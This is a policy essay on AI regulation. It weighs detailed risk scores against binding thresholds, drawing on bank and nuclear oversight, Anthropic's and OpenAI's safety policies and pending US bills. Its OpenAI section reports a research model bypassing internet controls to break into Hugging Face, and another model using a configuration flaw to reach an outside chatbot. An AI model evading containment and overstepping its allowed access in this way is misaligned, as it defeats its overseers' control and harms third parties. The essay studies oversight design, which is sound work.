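Even limited verification can change which arrangement is best. Suppose inspectors can check only whether the risk is above 0.5, and the regulator requires safeguards of 0.25 below that threshold and 0.75 above it. This is an if-then commitment, and its loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. With b = 0.3, that is less than the loss of 0.054 under discretion above a minimum. With b = 0.1, it is about twice the loss under full discretion. More generally, if inspectors can tell which of n equal ranges the risk falls in, the loss is 1/(12n²). For b =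 0.1, four ranges are enough to beat discretion above a minimum, but three are not quite.

Triggers therefore work better than detailed assessment when interests are far apart and outsiders can check at least a coarse condition. When interests are close or outsiders can check very little, detailed assessment works better, provided the regulator doesn't rely on an unverified score alone.

The two approaches can also work together. Suppose b = 0.1 and the regulator sets a minimum of 0.1 for models below the checkable line at 0.5 and 0.6 for models above it. Developers can choose any level at or above their minimum. The loss is 0.0073, less than the 0.0087 from a single minimum or the 0.021 from the trigger with fixed safeguards. A model with a risk of 0.55 gets safeguards of 0.6 instead of 0.45, but a model with a risk of 0.9 still gets only 0.8.

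## Combining a detailed score with a few binding lines

One of the best arrangements in the simple model was a mixture. A checkable trigger raised the minimum for riskier models, and developers chose freely above that minimum. Bank and nuclear regulators have paired detailed ratings with fixed lines for decades. In late 2026, AI developers and members of Congress proposed several broadly similar designs.

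### How the parts fit together

Suppose a regulator lets Heron's developer use its risk score to decide how strict the filters should be, how many people get access and what to test next. The regulator also draws two binding lines. A developer must secure the weights of any model with Heron's ability, and it may not release a model whose pessimistic estimate is above 20 expected deaths a year.

With filters, Heron is expected to cause 1 death a year on the best estimate and 10 on the pessimistic one, so the developer may release it. The line still requires the security work, which the developer could have skipped if it went by the best estimate alone. Security suits a line because nobody can recall stolen weights, and half-finished protection may not stop a thief. The score can govern filters because the developer can tighten them soon after release.

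When the score and the lines give different results, the stricter one applies. If a rival already sells a model as capable as Heron, Heron's marginal risk may be close to zero, but its developer must secure the weights anyway. If another model crosses neither line but has a worrying score, its developer must act on the score. If a low score could override a line, the line would be just one more input to the score. Developers will do some unnecessary work whenever a line is wrong, which is a good reason to have only a few lines.

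A regulator with a small staff could let the developer calculate the full score and have outsiders measure only what the binding lines depend on most, such as how often attackers get past the filters.

Someone also has to be able to move a line, because definitions go out of date. But if the developer can do this alone, the line will be least likely to hold when a valuable model reaches it. A regulator could let developers tighten their lines at any time but keep for itself the power to loosen them. A looser line would apply only to models whose training starts after the change, so nobody could loosen a line to let a finished model through.

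### A margin for error

If a line depends on an estimate, the rule also has to specify how sure a developer must be that it is below the line. Take Anthropic's limit of twice the normal rate of progress, and suppose the median estimate is 1.9. The estimate's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.25. This puts the true figure between about 1.2 and 3.1 with 95% probability, close to the spread METR found when it varied its assumptions. The chance that the true figure is over the limit is

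1 − Φ(ln(2/1.9) / 0.25) = 1 − Φ(0.205) ≈ 42%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A developer that compares its median with the limit would do nothing, despite a 42% chance of being over it.

To hold that chance to 10%, the developer has to act when its median estimate reaches

2 × e^(−1.28 × 0.25) ≈ 1.45.

Anthropic's private central estimate in August was just below 2. Under this rule, it would have had to act by then instead of waiting for its November determination.

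| Standard deviation (log scale) | Act at, for a 10% chance of being over | Act at, for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

The margin gives developers a reason to gather better evidence. A developer that cuts its standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.10 can wait until its estimate reaches 1.76. It could also overstate its certainty, so someone else should set the standard deviation, preferably by comparing the developer's past estimates with later, better ones.

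A margin can't make up for a very poor measurement. With a standard deviation of 0.50 and a 5% chance of error, the developer would have to act at 0.88, when its progress was slower than normal. The rule would then apply to almost every developer, as does a trigger that requires developers to rule out danger when their tests can't.

### Bank ratings and mandatory action

US bank examiners grade banks from 1 (best) to 5 on six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall grade, and they have wide discretion over how to respond to a poor one. After regulators let many failing lenders stay open in the 1980s, Congress added mandatory steps in a 1991 law. These steps, called prompt corrective action, are triggered mainly by low capital.

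A bank that falls below the minimum capital ratios must submit a plan to restore its capital and must limit its growth. If its tangible equity (roughly, shareholders' money minus items such as goodwill) falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. They can take another course only if they document why it would better serve the law's purpose.

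The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the system's results in 2011. Use of the mandatory steps had grown tenfold since 2008. But every bank that failed after going through them because of falling capital caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

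The GAO's main explanation was that a bank's capital usually falls only after bad loans, weak earnings and poor management have appeared. By the time a bank crosses a capital line, it may be past saving. Examiners could have acted earlier on their own ratings, but did not do so consistently. The GAO found that measures of asset quality and liquidity helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider extra triggers to force earlier action.

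This is evidence against a late trigger more than against triggers in general. It also leaves out any banks that raised capital to avoid the mandatory steps, an effect that regulators described as one of the system's benefits. Still, regulators could ignore the early warnings from the detailed ratings, and by the time the binding lines forced them to act, it was often too late. An AI policy could easily have the same gap if its score is advisory and its lines depend on proof of danger.

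International bank regulators have also set a lower limit on the risk calculations that German banks skewed in their own favour. Under a rule agreed in 2017, a bank can still use its own models, but the risk-weighted assets used to set its capital requirement can't total less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula.

Suppose the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion and an unbiased model would give €80 billion. If the bank skews its model to produce €60 billion, the minimum raises the figure to €72.5 billion, which removes five-eighths of the understatement. But the minimum has no effect if the bank skews an unbiased €95 billion down to €75 billion. And if the unbiased figure is €60 billion, the bank has to hold capital against €12.5 billion more than its risk justifies. The minimum limits the damage from bad estimates but doesn't correct the estimates themselves. The EU began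 phasing it in at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects banks' estimates.

### Reactors graded by colour

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tied calculated risk to preset responses. When inspectors find a significant fault in a plant's equipment or procedures, analysts estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

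| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The operator corrects the fault under routine inspection |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC makes an extra inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC makes a broader inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The NRC inspects the whole plant and may order further action |

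An operator can present its own calculation before the NRC finalizes a serious finding, but the NRC decides. In a 2006 review, the GAO counted more than 4,000 findings since 2001, and 79 of the country's 103 operating reactors had come under increased oversight at some point. Regulators and operators therefore had regular practice with the milder responses. AI developers have had no such practice with thresholds they have never declared crossed.

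The system missed one of its most serious cases, which workers discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in March 2002. Acid had eaten a cavity the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer, and it took more than a year to make its red finding final. But the reactor was already shut for refuelling, and the NRC used separate powers to keep it shut until 2004. A regulator that had to finish the score before acting would have been in a much worse position.

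AI regulators could copy the NRC's preset responses more easily than its calculations, which rely on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail.

### What binds in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy combines a detailed written assessment with fixed duties, but most of those duties concern information. Each Risk Report must cover the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered, a category that always includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its competitors' models make its contribution look small.

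Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must commission an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. That check doesn't cover whether Anthropic's risk assessments were right.

Reviewers who conduct a full external review must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the company's reasoning, redactions and conduct, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But Anthropic must obtain such a review only when its report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A review requested by the Trust can be private.

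These duties bind only Anthropic, and only because it has promised to follow them. A bad result in a Risk Report doesn't oblige it to withhold a model, except under two narrow promises to delay that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic can also move its lines. It revised the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, four months before it declared the threshold met. The July revision excluded cases in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic excluded them because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a reasonable reading, but no outsider had to approve it. The same update narrowed the required audience for fully unredacted reports, which had been all staff with regular clearance.

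### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI tightened its procedures after an internal research model escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and feedback. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", so its training runs do not yet have to meet that standard.

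OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out more definite procedures. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust a model's alignment. Staff use exposes the model to the internet, internal messages and source code, so safety depends more on alignment and monitoring.

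The reviews leave room for judgement, but OpenAI supplements them with some simple rules. Frontier training must run without internet access, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. OpenAI has good reason to automate this, because on September 20 a model in training used a configuration flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

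OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room fails. The system works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers can't avoid it by leaving a stop function out of their own programs.

These lines therefore bind models and individual researchers much more tightly than they bind OpenAI's leaders. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. Constantin reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework when Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but still applied the existing threshold to that model. OpenAI followed its own rule despite the inconvenient result, though no outsider could have made it do so.

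Outside measurement at OpenAI is at an early stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for disputes and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

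On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide standards. These would include "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The education researcher Stephen Downes, in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too dismissive of the safeguards requirement, which could be strict if a regulator judged the evidence. But an evolving limit binds a developer only if someone else decides when it changes.

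### A waiting period before models help build their successors

In his November essay, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The speed limit is the clearest binding line. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could increase the waiting period substantially.

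A fixed number of days is easy to check, and an inspector could read a company's logs to see which models its researchers had used. Someone would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable than the last.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which it calls an experiment. It starts after the company finishes training any model that advances the frontier. This wait binds only Anthropic, which can end it, while the longer one would bind every developer covered by the law, if the law existed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

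Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, supposes that self-improving AI escapes human control after six more generations of models. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay this by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

Progress would continue during the wait, though, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If a new model lets them work 20% faster than the old one, they would lose only 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work at the old pace during a 14-day wait, and 18 days during a 90-day wait. The wait therefore slows progress only a little, and it is useful mostly because it gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Fourteen days is short for that too. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk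 Report, so a review that began with the 14-day wait would normally finish after the wait had ended.

Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and will extend the delay if it is still dissatisfied in January. This probably did more for safety than a two-week wait would have. But no published condition required the delay or specifies what would be good enough for training to begin.

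### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would give the government a larger role. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |
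| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

None of the bills is law yet. If Congress passed them, they would bind every developer they covered, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. Developers could also no longer amend their own lines. Under the MONITOR Act, a model could not go on sale until someone approved it, so an unresolved dispute about the evidence would delay the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be released unless the government blocked it, so a slow or unsure regulator might let it through.

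The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because its tests would come before internal use of a model as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could also make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This could turn a measurement like Anthropic's twofold acceleration into a legal limit. CAISI would then have to decide matters that Anthropic decided for itself, such as what baseline to use, how much error to allow and whether forecasts count.

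The draft's main weakness, as Hashim and colleagues point out, is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a developer progressing at twice its old rate would make as much progress as it used to make in three years. The Commerce Secretary, however, would have the discretion to issue emergency orders halting AI work almost immediately, long before the standards meant to guide that discretion took effect.

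### Crowding just under a line

Developers have an incentive to stop just short of any line that is expensive to cross, or to report that they have. Suppose full safeguards cost $500 million and are required only once acceleration reaches 2. A developer at 2.01 can save the $500 million by finding a reason to report 1.99.

A score can remove most of this incentive. If the regulator phases in the same safeguards evenly between 1.2 and 2, a developer that reports 1.99 has to pay about $494 million, so staying under the line saves it only $6 million. But every developer between 1.2 and 2 has some reason to understate its acceleration, because each 0.1 it takes off the estimate saves $62.5 million.

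Legal liability can also give developers already below the line a reason to reduce risk further. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. If compliance were a complete defence, a developer just under the line would have much less reason to do more. Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes, though, because the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

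A safety margin makes crowding less dangerous, but the combined risk is still considerable when many developers stop at the margin. If ten of them stopped at 1.45 in the earlier example, each would have a 10% chance of a true score above 2. If their errors were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was above 2. A regulator that expects crowding should therefore base the margin on the combined risk from the whole group.

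### Drawing the wrong lines

A small set of lines will probably miss something important. Silicon Valley Bank was in the best regulatory category for capital shortly before it failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but most of those losses did not count against its regulatory capital, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Supervisors' detailed assessment had caught weaknesses that the capital lines missed. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, roughly triple the number at its peers, but had been slow to force it to fix the problems.

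AI developers have already drawn lines in the wrong places. Anthropic once planned to require its stronger ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In October 2024, it changed this trigger into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered needed those safeguards. A line that misses a dangerous model is more worrying than one that is too strict. For example, a line that applied only before public release would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

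Regulators can reduce this problem by drawing some lines that don't depend on predicting the right threat. A rule that training must run without internet access, or that a developer must be able to stop any model within a minute, is useful against many kinds of failure. Following such rules doesn't show that a model is safe to release, so the developer still needs a detailed assessment. The bank failures suggest that the assessment should also have a fixed consequence. For instance, if an independent reviewer rates a risk as high in an area with no line, the regulator could have 30 days to impose a requirement or publish its reasons for not doing so.

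### Using the score to argue a line away

A developer can find plenty in a detailed assessment to argue that a particular line is unnecessary. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, the company both made the argument and judged it, and no rule limited how far it could relax the standard.

The NRC lets operators make similar arguments within a limit. A reactor's licence sets how long the plant may run with important equipment out of service. If an emergency diesel generator fails, for example, many licences have traditionally required the operator to repair it within 72 hours or start shutting the reactor down. Approved operators can now use a risk model accepted by the NRC to calculate a longer period if the rest of the plant is in good enough condition. They can never extend the period beyond 30 days.

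The NRC's approach lets good evidence correct a line that is too strict, while the 30-day limit contains the damage if the calculation is wrong. The 72.5% minimum for banks has the same purpose as the 30-day limit. An AI regulator could use this method for requirements that a developer can partly meet, such as limits on the number of users or the length of a waiting period.

For a new kind of model with no record of accurate risk estimates, the regulator might allow requirements to be tightened but not relaxed. For example, if it could lengthen a 60-day wait but not shorten it, a developer could use its risk score to argue against extra time but not to avoid the first 60 days. The drawback is that developers of harmless models would have to wait 60 days to use them in research, however good their evidence was.
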